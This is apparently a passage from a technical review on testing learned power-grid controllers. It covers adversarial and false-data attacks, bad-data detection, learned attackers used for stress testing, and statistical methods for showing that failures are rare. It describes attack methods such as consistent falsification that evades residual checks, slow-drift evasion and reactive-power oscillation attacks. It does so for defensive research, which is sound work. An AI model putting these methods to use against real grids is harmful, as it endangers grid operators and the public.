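Suppose three meters measure the same voltage, each with a typical error of 0.003, and report 1.000, 1.001 and 1.000. The best estimate is their average, and *r* is 0.07. With three readings and one unknown, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 9.2, so the readings pass. If an attacker changes the third reading to 1.100, *r* rises to 733 and the check fails. A second test compares each reading's mismatch with its expected size and identifies the third meter as the likely source of the error. But if the attacker raises all three readings by 0.1, the differences between them don't change, so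 *r* is still 0.07 and the readings pass.

On a network with many meters, this check would probably catch much of what Chung and Zhang's attacker does. Neither FGSM nor PGD is constrained to keep the altered voltages consistent with each other or with the measured power flows. Voltages at neighbouring buses could appear to differ by up to 0.2, which would require enormous flows between them. The experiment passes the altered readings to the controller without any check.

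False data is harder to detect when the readings are consistent with one another. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* that an attacker who knows the grid model can shift the estimated state without changing the mismatch between the readings and the estimate. Xiao and Weng found that an attacker may not need the model, since past measurements can reveal which combinations of readings are physically possible.

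Checks over time can help, because a sudden jump in the estimated state looks suspicious even if all the readings agree. An attacker can avoid such a jump by changing the values slowly. On a 118-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues let the attacker shift a voltage angle by 0.02 degrees per step. A test for unusual changes over time detected 14% of these attacks, and a test for unusual combinations of voltages across the grid detected 48%. The second test detected every attack when the shift was 0.05 degrees per step. Monitoring the communication network caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the numbers inside them.

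Distribution networks are especially exposed because they have few meters. Operators fill the gaps with demand forecasts, which can be wrong by about 30%, so the estimator has little to check a false reading against. In Xia's model, typically only about 1% of a change in a solar unit's reported power showed up as a mismatch in that reading, and the estimator treated the rest as a real change in the grid.

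Xia then tested 1,654 requests to let solar units export more power that would all bring the voltage close to its upper limit. The attacker falsified the solar units' data in a consistent way. A safety check that used state estimation, bad-data tests and a full power flow calculation approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Adding voltage readings from a few customers' smart meters, which the attacker did not control, reduced this to 3.1%. The stricter check also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all within 1% of the limit. When Xia redesigned the attack to target the stricter check, 20% of unsafe requests got through even after a correction to the check.

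Bad-data checks remove large, inconsistent errors, so adversarial training is better suited to the errors that pass them. A more realistic training attacker would control a limited set of sensors and make only alterations that the operator's checks would accept. Training would then skip attacks that the checks would block, giving the controller more practice with those that get through.

### Other defences

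Some researchers use forecast errors to choose the altered states. Chung and Zhang describe a 2025 method that trains a voltage controller on the worst conditions within the forecast range for solar output and demand. If the forecast range for a solar farm is 40 to 60 kilowatts, the controller is trained on the most damaging value in that range. Unlike a fixed limit of 0.1, these limits have a clear meaning, and operators can check them against past forecasts. But they describe uncertainty about the weather and customers, and an intruder has no reason to stay within them.

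Another approach adds a penalty during training whenever a small change in the readings would change the controller's action. Zhang and colleagues justified this in 2020 with a bound on the harm an attacker can do:

$$\text{largest loss of total reward}\ \le\ 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

Here γ is the discount factor, *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and *D* measures how much an altered reading can change the probabilities of the controller's actions. If no permitted alteration changes these probabilities, *D* is zero and the attacker can do no harm.

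The bound gives a reason to expect that the penalty should help, but it is too loose to serve as a safety guarantee. With γ at 0.995, the value Chung and Zhang used, the bound multiplies *D* by about 80,000 *R*ₘₐₓ. The total discounted reward cannot change by more than 400 *R*ₘₐₓ, so the bound is informative only if *D* is below about 0.5%.

The penalty worked much better than training on attacked frames. The controller trained with it won every point of *Pong* under the same PGD attack. A 2024 voltage controller that Chung and Zhang cite uses a similar penalty for a group of solar inverters. The method is limited in voltage control because a controller should react differently to voltages of 0.96 and 1.04, but an attacker with a bound of 0.1 can make one look like the other. A penalty that stops the controller from reacting to such differences also stops it from correcting real voltage problems.

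Researchers can also train the attacker and the controller together. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained measurement attackers by reinforcement learning, without access to the controller's gradients. Earlier attacks had made simulated robots stop, but the learned attacker made them run in the wrong direction. Training the attacker and controller in turn produced controllers that better withstood strong attacks. Wu and colleagues list heavy computing requirements and poor generalisation among the main open problems for such defences.

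A 2023 study of microgrids, small networks that can run on their own, also trained an attacker and a defender. As Chung and Zhang summarise it, the attacker looks for the smallest change in the inverters' settings that makes the microgrid unstable. These settings determine how strongly each inverter responds to changes on the grid. The attack changes how the grid behaves but leaves the measurements correct, so it is more like disconnecting a line than falsifying a reading.

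*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect attacks using reinforcement learning. A virtual power plant is a company or program that runs many small solar units and batteries as if they were one plant. It usually has no model of the surrounding network, so it cannot run the state estimation described above. In this method, it instead makes small, secret changes to the output of some units and measures the voltage at others. If the voltage does not respond as expected, someone may have tampered with the data or the commands. Reinforcement learning sets the size of these changes, using a running estimate of what kind of attacker is present.

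Their attacker can add false values to voltage readings, change the output commands sent to the units, or block new data so that the operator receives old readings. On the 123-bus network, the best version scored about 0.70 to 0.72 out of 1 for identifying which of the three attacks was under way, compared with about 0.50 to 0.52 for secret changes of random size. The researchers did not test attackers who replay old recordings or coordinate attacks on many units. The method does not improve how a controller acts on false readings, so an operator who receives an alarm still has to decide which measurements to trust.

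## Using learned attackers to test a finished controller

An attacker can also search for weaknesses in a finished controller before anyone connects it to a real grid. Pan and colleagues did this by training an opponent against the frozen KAIST controller.

### Why random tests miss failures

The weighted random opponent from the 2020 contest could disconnect one of ten lines each day. Over a week, that allows 10⁷ (ten million) sequences of seven targets, even without counting the timing of each attack. If only one sequence causes a blackout and all are equally likely, random testing needs ten million simulated weeks on average to find it. A learned attacker may need far fewer. If the first two disconnections push another line close to its capacity and this raises the attacker's reward, training makes the attacker more likely to repeat those two, and it can then search for later disconnections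 that cause a blackout.

Testing with a learned attacker works only if the reward changes as the attacker gets closer to a failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) points out that a well-trained controller earns a high reward in almost every test, so the reward does little to guide the search. In one of its benchmarks, balancing a pole on a cart, every successful run earns exactly the same reward. The simplest grid reward, one point for each step without a blackout, has the same flaw.

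Their method therefore does not use the reward. It concentrates some tests on the starting conditions that look hardest and spreads the others evenly, because a controller can pass a hard test and still fail an easier one. This took less than half as much testing as random testing, although none of the benchmarks was a power grid.

### Attackers with no knowledge of the grid

Adversarial Resilience Learning, a line of research that began in Oldenburg in 2018, leaves the choice of attack almost entirely to the attacker. In *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) define it as two groups of learning programs sharing a simulated system. Attackers try to push the system out of normal operation, and defenders try to prevent this. Fischer and colleagues hoped that programs starting with no information would find attacks that experts had not thought of.

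In *The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation*, Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost (2020) describe attacker and defender programs whose sensors and controls have no labels. A program receives a number within some range but is not told that the number is, for example, a voltage. Neither program is told that the other exists, so the defender cannot tell an attack from a surge of solar power.

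The test used a model of a city's grid with 40 loads and 22 transformers. The defender started with 10,000 points and lost some whenever equipment went offline, for example 20 for a transformer and 10 for a line. The attacker won points in several rounds, and the defender's reward also rose during training.

The programs learned from a reward based on the average voltage at their sensors, which limits the kinds of attack they learn. If an attacker raises the voltage to 1.10 in one district and lowers it to 0.90 in another, the average stays at 1.00 and the attacker gains nothing, although both districts have a voltage problem.

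In these contests the defender keeps learning, so they do not test a finished controller. Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, came closer by training an attacker against voltage controllers that follow a fixed rule:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t-D\,(V_t-1)$$

Here *q* is the reactive power that a solar plant supplies, *V* is the voltage where it connects, and *D* sets how strongly the plant reacts. If the voltage is too high, the plant supplies less reactive power at the next step. An attacker who controls other plants can exploit that delay. The attacker supplies as much reactive power as possible, waits for the controllers to compensate, and then switches to absorbing as much as possible. The controllers are now pushing the voltage in the same direction as the attacker. Earlier researchers worked out this attack by hand and calculated that it could nearly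 double the attacker's effect.

The learned attacker controlled plants at three connection points and could read only the voltages there. It found the same back-and-forth attack without any hint and switched direction faster than the handmade version. But it learned only to push the voltage too high, because the simulated grid already tended toward high voltage and the attacker's random exploration never lowered the voltage enough to earn a reward. The study therefore doesn't show how the controllers would perform against an attack that lowers the voltage.

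The simulation also made the attack easier. The researchers made the solar plants unusually large so that the effect would appear quickly, and they left out the rules on how fast a plant may change the voltage. They note that a real operator would disconnect the attacker after the first swing.

The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*, updated in July 2026, reports that the team now converts a trained program's strategy into a decision tree, a list of yes-or-no rules that people can read. Engineers can then check whether the strategy makes sense or relies on a statistical accident in the training data. Industry partners also supplied known trouble spots, such as a street in Vienna where many residents charge electric cars at the same time, and the attacker quickly learned to exploit this. Training from scratch takes several million simulation steps. Veith,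 who leads the group, considers tests on a real grid "hardly feasible" for now.

### Searching for the most likely failure

An attacker that only tries to cause damage may find a very unlikely blackout, such as one that requires six unrelated lines to fail within an hour. Engineers learn more from failures that could plausibly happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding such failures in aircraft collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close.

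The method needs a probability for each disturbance *x* in each state *s* of the simulator. It then searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in the set *E* of failures:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s_T\in E$$

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but this formula multiplies probabilities, so the attacker's reward is the logarithm of each probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. At the end of a run, the attacker receives a fixed bonus if a failure has occurred. If not, it receives a penalty equal to the "miss distance", which for aircraft is how close they came to each other. The penalty is smaller for nearer misses, so the attacker can learn to get closer to a failure before it has found one.

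On a grid, the disturbances could be line outages, and the miss distance could be the spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line. Suppose two sequences both cause a blackout. In the first, a storm disconnects one line, with a probability of 0.001, and then its neighbour, with a probability of 0.05 because the storm is still there. In the second, three unrelated lines fail, each with a probability of 0.001. If we ignore the steps when nothing happens, the sequences have probabilities of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and the natural logarithms of these are −9.9 and −20.7. The bonus is the same for both, so the attacker learns to choose the storm sequence.

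Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, now an international standard, in 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. The search found a near-collision in 18 of them. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

They also searched for cases where ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. They ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search for failure in one and safety in the other. Among 27,000 flight paths, the search found 28 such cases, and 39 where TCAS failed but ACAS X did not. A grid operator could use the same technique to look for days on which a learned controller causes a blackout that existing practice would have avoided.

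No published work seems to apply adaptive stress testing to a learned grid controller. Doing so would require realistic outage probabilities that account for storms causing several outages together. Deliberate attacks are harder to include because nobody has reliable probabilities for what an intruder will do.

### Three attackers against one grid controller

The most direct test of a grid controller comes from Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They wanted to give numerical meaning to the robustness that European law requires of high-risk AI systems. They took an existing controller for Grid2Op's 14-substation grid and ran it for 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. Three measurement attackers altered its readings of generation, demand and line flows:

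- The random attacker imitates faulty equipment. At each step, it alters one more reading with a set probability, between 20% and 100%. It replaces the reading with zero in a fifth of cases and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. Each fault lasts 30 minutes on average.
- The gradient-based attacker changes readings at every step by up to 10%, so that the controller's preferred action looks less attractive. It estimates the gradient by nudging each reading and watching how the controller's output changes.
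- The learned attacker uses reinforcement learning to decide when to attack and how. It can do nothing, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or use a gradient attack of up to 10% to steer the controller towards a particular action.

Robustness is how little performance falls under attack. The researchers measured it by comparing total reward and the number of steps before a blackout when the controller received attacked readings and when it received correct ones. They also counted how often the attack changed the controller's decision and scored how similar the new action was to the original, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Another measure was total reward divided by the number of times the controller acted.

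To see why that last measure is useful, suppose a controller with correct readings survives 1,000 steps, earns 50,000 points and acts 100 times. Under attack, it survives 950 steps, earns 47,500 points and acts 250 times. Survival and reward both fall only to 95% of normal, but reward per action falls from 500 to 190, or 38% of normal. The controller keeps the grid running only by intervening far more often, which can add to operating costs.

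Resilience is how quickly and fully performance recovers. The researchers measured it by the time from the start of a decline to its lowest point, the time from that point to the best recovery, and the area between the reward curves with and without the attack. In one example with the gradient-based attacker, reward declined for about 190 steps (roughly 16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (roughly 9 hours).

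| Attacker | Reward and survival, compared with normal | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Declines per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | Above 90% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 0.64 |
| Random, 100% | Partly below 90% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 0.84 |
| Gradient-based | Above 90% | 1.7 | 0.240 | 0.62 |
| Learned | Below 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.38 |

The gradient-based attacker changed fewer than two of the controller's decisions in 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days, and the new actions often resembled the old ones. Testing with this attacker alone would therefore have made the controller look very robust, while giving little evidence of what happens when false readings do mislead it.

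Like the gradient attacks on the voltage controller, this attack does not plan ahead, whereas the learned attacker can wait until a wrong action would do lasting damage.

However, the comparison overstates the value of learning because the learned attacker was also allowed more extreme alterations. It could set three readings at once to zero or to a huge number, while the gradient-based attacker had to keep its changes within 10%. The bad-data checks described earlier would probably catch many of those extreme values. A fairer test would compare the damage done by the learned attacker with the damage done by one choosing at random from the same list of alterations. The study also covers only one controller, so it cannot show whether others are equally vulnerable.

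Resilience measures make sense only alongside survival. The learned attacker did by far the most harm but caused the fewest declines per 1,000 steps, probably because many of its episodes ended in a blackout, after which there was no recovery to measure and no further decline to count. Some resilience measures are also noisy. As the random attacker's probability of attacking rose from 20% to 100%, the area between the reward curves went from 47 to 146, then to 55, 111 and 78 per 1,000 steps.

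### Sorting failures into types

A long search can produce thousands of failures, too many for engineers to study one by one. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) grouped such failures automatically. They ran three controllers on a 118-substation grid with an opponent, using 1,662 one-week scenarios with ten random seeds each. One controller never acted, and the other two were learned and used topology actions. The inactive controller failed in 99% of its 16,620 runs and the learned ones in about 70% of theirs, for a total of 39,635 failures.

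For each failure, the researchers recorded the state of the grid one step before the end, including line loadings, disconnected lines and altered substations. A clustering algorithm then found five groups of similar records.

| Distinguishing feature | Inactive controller | First learned controller | Second learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many altered substations | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Low demand in parts of the grid | 26% | 19% | 22% |
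| Many disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| High power flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Very high generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The learned controllers greatly reduced failures with many disconnected lines, but most of their remaining failures came after they had altered several substations. The switching may not have caused those blackouts, because a controller that survives longer has more time to change substations, and this group had the longest survival times. Researchers could test whether the switching was the cause by rerunning the same weeks and returning the substations to their normal arrangement before the failure.

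Lehna and colleagues also trained models to warn of a coming failure. The best one used the state of the grid to predict failure in one, three or five steps, or no failure soon. It was right 82% of the time, and 87% when it only had to separate failure from survival. It did not predict which of the five types of failure would occur. Five steps (25 minutes) before a blackout, it still gave survival an average probability of 38%, partly because a sudden attack can bring down a grid that looks healthy.

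These figures would not carry over directly to a control room, because the researchers built a data set in which half the examples preceded a failure. If one moment in 1,000 preceded a failure, and the model wrongly raised an alarm in 10% of safe moments, operators would see about 100 false alarms for every real one.

The analysis also exposed a fault in the test. In 4,057 cases, about a tenth of the total, the opponent had disconnected one line whose loss always led to a blackout within three steps. The remaining lines could not meet the demand in that area, and the controllers could not reduce it. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the simulated environment. A tester who had not sorted the failures might have blamed the controllers for all of them.

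### How much a search can establish

A single failure disproves the claim that a controller survives every permitted attack. The tester can confirm the failure by replaying the same disturbances with the same random seeds. But the result applies only to that controller in that simulator. Before drawing conclusions about a real grid, engineers have to check whether any available action could have prevented the blackout, and whether the simulator left out a safeguard, such as the rule that would have disconnected the attacker in the 2022 voltage study. They also need to estimate how likely the disturbances are.

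A search that finds no failure proves much less. When adaptive stress testing returned no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A learned attacker may miss a failure because it trained too briefly, its reward was unhelpful, or it had too few kinds of attack available.

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, show that a plan can be unsafe even when a search finds no attack that defeats it. They studied a fixed plan for generation and voltages on a 14-node grid, not a learned controller. Their program alternated between improving the plan and improving a set of ten attacks on the grid's lines until both stopped changing. The final plan withstood all ten attacks. They then tested it on a million random combinations of line outages, and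 17.7% of these led to violations of voltage or power limits.

The attacks had settled into local optima, where no small change made them more damaging to the grid, although much more damaging attacks existed. Meanwhile, the plan had adapted to those ten attacks in particular. Random testing, usually the weaker method, found the problem easily because the failures were common. Testers should therefore use random tests to find frequent failures that lie outside the attacker's search, and learned attackers to find rare ones.

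Dawson and Fan's own solution was to look for many different attacks instead of a few optimal ones. Their program draws each attack *y* on a plan *x* with a probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{S(x,y)}$$

where *p*₀ is how likely the outages are and *S* is how much harm they do. Because the draws are random, the program can leave a local optimum and explore elsewhere. The resulting plan cost more to run on average, but none of the random tests turned out worse than the attacks the program had predicted. They demonstrated this only on grids with 14 and 57 nodes, and the larger one took ten times as long.

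### Keeping test attackers out of training

Once a tester has found a failure, the obvious next step is to train the controller on it. *RADIUM* (2024), a study of robot failures, does this without discarding what the controller already does well. One way to write its aim is to choose new network weights θ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\theta,\phi_i)-J^*\big]_+\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

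Each φ is a failure the search has found, *J* is the cost the controller incurs in it, and *J*\* is the highest acceptable cost. The brackets keep only the cost above *J*\*, so a repaired failure adds nothing. The second term penalises moving far from the original weights θ₀, and λ sets its strength. The researchers got better results by sampling a varied set of repaired controllers than by following the gradient to a single one.

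After such a repair, the old failures are no longer an independent test, because the controller has been trained on them, just as Dawson and Fan's plan had been adapted to its ten attacks. Setting aside some scenarios for testing is not enough if the attacker stays the same. Chung and Zhang, for instance, kept their test demand patterns out of training but used the same two attack methods in both training and testing.

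Haider and colleagues went further by testing their defence first on fixed attacks that were new to it, and then against the retrained attacker described earlier. The retrained attacker, which had access to the defender's latest settings, revealed weaknesses that depended on the grid's layout and that the fixed attacks had not exposed.

A procedure that keeps the two kinds of attacker apart could work as follows:

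1. One team finds failures with its own attackers and uses them to train the controller.
2. The team freezes the controller and hands it to a second team, which has not shared its attack methods.
3. The second team trains new attackers from scratch against the frozen controller, using several algorithms and kinds of disturbance, and also runs random tests.
4. If the developers use any of the resulting failures to improve the controller, those attacks become training material. The next test needs new ones.

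The second team should report how many rounds of testing and repair took place. If it reveals every failure and the developers repair each one, the controller may gradually adapt to that team's habits, even if each round uses new attackers.

Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, so old failures remain useful for checking that a new repair has not undone an earlier one. The group at the University of Oldenburg compares its controller's current decisions with the rules in its earlier decision trees. Where they differ, the controller trains on the old cases again.

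## How many simulated runs it takes to show that failure is rare

Pan and colleagues' best controllers completed all ten three-day scenarios when tested without attacks. A record without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but after only ten runs that limit is very high.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a controller has an unknown probability *p* of blacking out the grid in any one run. Suppose also that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one gives no clue to the next. The controller completes one run with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value is the 95% upper confidence bound:

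$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten runs, the bound is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%. A controller that blacks out the grid in a quarter of all runs would still complete ten in a row without a blackout about 6% of the time, so ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

| Clean runs | Failure rates ruled out | Test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% | Three-day scenarios used by Pan and colleagues |
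| 24 | Above 12% | Weeks in the 2020 contest |
| 50 | Above 5.8% | Days used by Chung and Zhang |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | |

After *n* independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. If each run simulates a week, a failure rate of 0.1% means one blackout every 19 years on average. Showing that the rate is lower takes about 3,000 simulated weeks, or 58 years, without a blackout.

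Each failure during the test increases the number of runs needed. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 runs. With two failures, it takes about 6,300.

A controller's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, the controller has about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

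This much testing is practical in a power flow simulator. The LightSim2Grid solver computes one week of power flows on the 186-line grid in about half a second, so 3,000 weeks take less than half an hour on one core. The controller's own calculations take additional time. Producing 3,000 weeks that differ enough from each other is harder.

### Why similar scenarios count for less

Chung and Zhang's 50 test days came from only three demand patterns. If the pattern alone determined whether the controller failed, the 50 days would amount to three independent tests, and three tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%. In practice, the 50 days are equivalent to somewhere between three and 50 independent tests. Counting their 1,200 hourly steps as separate tests would overstate the evidence even more, because the grid usually changes little from one hour to the next.

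Repeating a scenario with new random seeds also adds less than it seems to. Lehna and colleagues ran each of 1,662 weeks with ten seeds, for 16,620 runs per controller. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the failure rate equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of runs per week and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of runs from the same week. If ρ were 0.5, the 16,620 runs would provide about as much information as 3,000 independent ones.

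Assessors rarely know how correlated their tests are. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, go further and show that additional clean tests can eventually reduce an assessor's justified confidence. Consider two explanations for a clean record:

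- The tests are independent, and the system fails once in 100,000 uses.
- The system fails once in 10,000 uses, but the tests are so alike that if it passes the first, it passes them all.

After 1,000 clean tests, both explanations fit the record well. After 300,000, the good system with independent tests would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, while the worse system with identical tests would still have a 99.99% chance. A cautious assessor therefore has to give the second explanation more weight as the clean record grows. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases might be unusually easy, or that the test might miss some failures.

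The effect disappears if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also pass any number of tests. Salako and Zhao think a simple nuclear protection system could be faultless, but not self-driving software that relies on machine learning. A learned grid controller is more like the self-driving software, so its testers need varied scenarios and independent checks for failure as well as many runs.

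### Estimating a small failure rate

An upper bound may be enough for deciding whether a controller is acceptable, but comparing risks requires an estimate of the failure rate itself. In *n* independent runs, a controller fails *np* times on average, and for small *p* the count typically varies by about √(*np*). Dividing the variation by the average gives the relative error *e*:

$$e\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\approx\frac{1}{p\,e^2}$$

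Estimating a failure rate of 0.001 to within 10% takes 1/(0.001 × 0.01) = 100,000 runs. The precision depends on the number of failures observed, and a 10% error always requires about 100 of them. A failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about ten million runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of rare-event methods, gives the same figure.

A rough estimate takes far fewer runs. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that 11 occurrences of a rare event are enough to estimate its probability within a factor of two with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of 0.001, observing 11 failures takes about 11,000 runs on average.

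LightSim2Grid would take about 15 hours on one core to compute the power flows for 100,000 weeks. EMT simulation is far slower. *Simulation and AI for Critical Infrastructure* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2024) explains that a grid combines processes lasting from microseconds to minutes, and that electronic switches repeatedly change the equations the program has to solve.

*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark for ParaEMT, an open-source program for simulating electromagnetic transients. On a reduced model of the western US grid with 240 buses, one simulated second takes 29 seconds on one core and 28 seconds on eight. At 30 seconds per simulated second, a ten-second run takes five minutes, and 100,000 runs take about 347 days if they are done one after another.

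This figure is only an illustration, since Almada and colleagues caution against using the benchmark to predict the runtime of a large set of simulations. The runs are independent, so 100 computers could share them and finish in about three and a half days. By then, demand and generation would have changed, and operators would need a new estimate. Simulating one week at this level of detail would take about 210 days, so nobody could test a controller on thousands of such weeks.

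### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Let *p*(*x*) be the real probability of a disturbance *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability with which the tester simulates it. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimator:

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{failure in run } i\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

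Suppose a short circuit is equally likely on each of 100 lines. On line A, it causes a serious overload 10% of the time, and on the other lines it never does. The overall probability of an overload is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so plain sampling needs about 100,000 runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

Now the tester simulates line A in half of the runs and splits the rest equally among the other 99 lines. In 2,000 runs, line A comes up about 1,000 times and causes about 100 overloads. Each of these counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, because the tester chose line A 50 times as often as it would normally come up. The estimate is 100 × 0.02/2,000 = 0.001. About 1,900 runs are enough for a 10% error, roughly a fiftieth of the original number of runs.

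The method can be misleading if the tester overlooks a dangerous line. Suppose short circuits on line B also cause an overload 10% of the time, so that the true probability is 0.002. Line B comes up only about ten times in 2,000 runs, and there is a 36% chance that none of those runs produces an overload. In that case the tester would report about 0.001, half the true value, with a small apparent error. The estimator is still unbiased, because the occasional overloads on line B are weighted heavily enough to bring the average over many repeated studies up to the true value, but this doesn't protect a tester who runs the study only once.

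The cross-entropy method searches for a good sampling distribution automatically. Almada and colleagues use it for the brief faults described earlier, whose power swings can overload distant equipment. Here, each fault disconnects one of a line's three phases for a short time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with an equal probability for each of 329 lines and an average disconnection time of one second, ten times the assumed real average.
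2. Simulate 250 faults and keep the 25 that cause the most overload time.
3. Move the sampling probabilities and the average duration 10% of the way towards those of the worst 25.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 rounds, then fix the sampling distribution.
5. Simulate a new batch of faults and calculate the weighted estimate from these alone.

A line starts with a probability of about 0.3%. If it accounts for five of the worst 25 faults, or 20%, its new probability is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.3%. A line that never appears among the worst faults keeps a small probability, so the final batch can still include it.

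Subset simulation divides a rare event into less rare stages. If one week in ten includes a heavily loaded line, one in ten of those weeks leads to an overload, and one in ten of those overloads causes a blackout, the probability of a blackout in any given week is 0.001. Estimating the probability of each stage separately is much easier than waiting for blackouts to occur in simulation. According to *SCARCE*, the main difficulty is choosing the stages, because experts normally have to define them by hand.

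### Replacing detailed simulations with a faster model

EMT simulation is slow even with better sampling, so Almada and colleagues use a version of their simplified power-swing model as a fast surrogate. It has two adjustable numbers. One is the fraction of a line's normal coupling that remains while a phase is disconnected. The other is the strength of a random disturbance at the two ends of the line, which represents effects the model leaves out.

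The researchers fitted both numbers to 1,150 EMT runs, covering faults on 25 lines in 46 operating states. The best fit for the coupling was 0.516, lower than the two-thirds that counting the two remaining phases would suggest. They then tested the model on 25 other lines, with a longer disconnection than in the fitting runs. Its predictions of voltage angles and frequencies differed from the EMT results by an average of 9.8%, compared with 24% to 40% for a version that used a coupling of two-thirds and no random disturbance. One simulation took about 0.19 seconds.

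The table shows the estimated probability that a fault causes more than a given amount of overload time, summed across all monitored lines, within ten seconds. The run counts for cross-entropy include the 5,000 runs used to find the sampling distribution.

| Total overload time | Estimated probability | Cross-entropy runs | Relative error | Plain sampling runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
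| Above 0 s | 5.6% | 30,000 | 3.0% | 125,000 | 1.2% |
| Above 0.5 s | 2.6% | 45,000 | 2.1% | 175,000 | 1.5% |
| Above 5 s | 0.77% | 110,000 | 3.0% | 250,000 | 2.2% |
| Above 10 s | 0.27% | 160,000 | 7.1% | 300,000 | 3.4% |

The cross-entropy method took less computing time in every case, but its estimates were less precise. For overloads above ten seconds, it would have needed about 690,000 runs to match the precision that plain sampling reached with 300,000. With equal numbers of runs, it was more precise than plain sampling only at the two middle thresholds. The method always fitted its sampling distribution to the faults with the most overload time, whichever threshold the researchers wanted to study, so the distribution suited some thresholds better than others.

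The cross-entropy method and plain sampling gave nearly the same probabilities, but both used the same surrogate, so their agreement confirms only the sampling and not the surrogate. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how often the surrogate predicts an overload. More runs make that estimate more precise but don't correct errors in the surrogate.

Almada and colleagues did not check the overload probabilities against EMT simulation. A 10% average error in angles and frequencies could change these probabilities a little or a lot, depending on whether it moves cases across the overload threshold. They also applied the model to all 329 lines, although they had compared it with EMT runs on only 50. They assumed a distribution for the fault durations and assumed that every disconnected phase reconnects successfully. They describe the method as a proof of concept because each estimate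 took hours.

An earlier study by Almada and colleagues, on the 118-node grid, shows how much the surrogate can matter. They assumed the strength of the random disturbance instead of fitting it to EMT runs. The probability of more than half a second of overload was 13.1% with the disturbance in the model and 3.4% without it. For more than ten seconds, the probabilities were 0.21% and about 0.0002%, although the researchers warn that their tests were too small to establish the 0.0002% figure. The two sampling methods agreed closely at half a second whether or not the model included the disturbance, so their agreement could not show which version was closer to reality.

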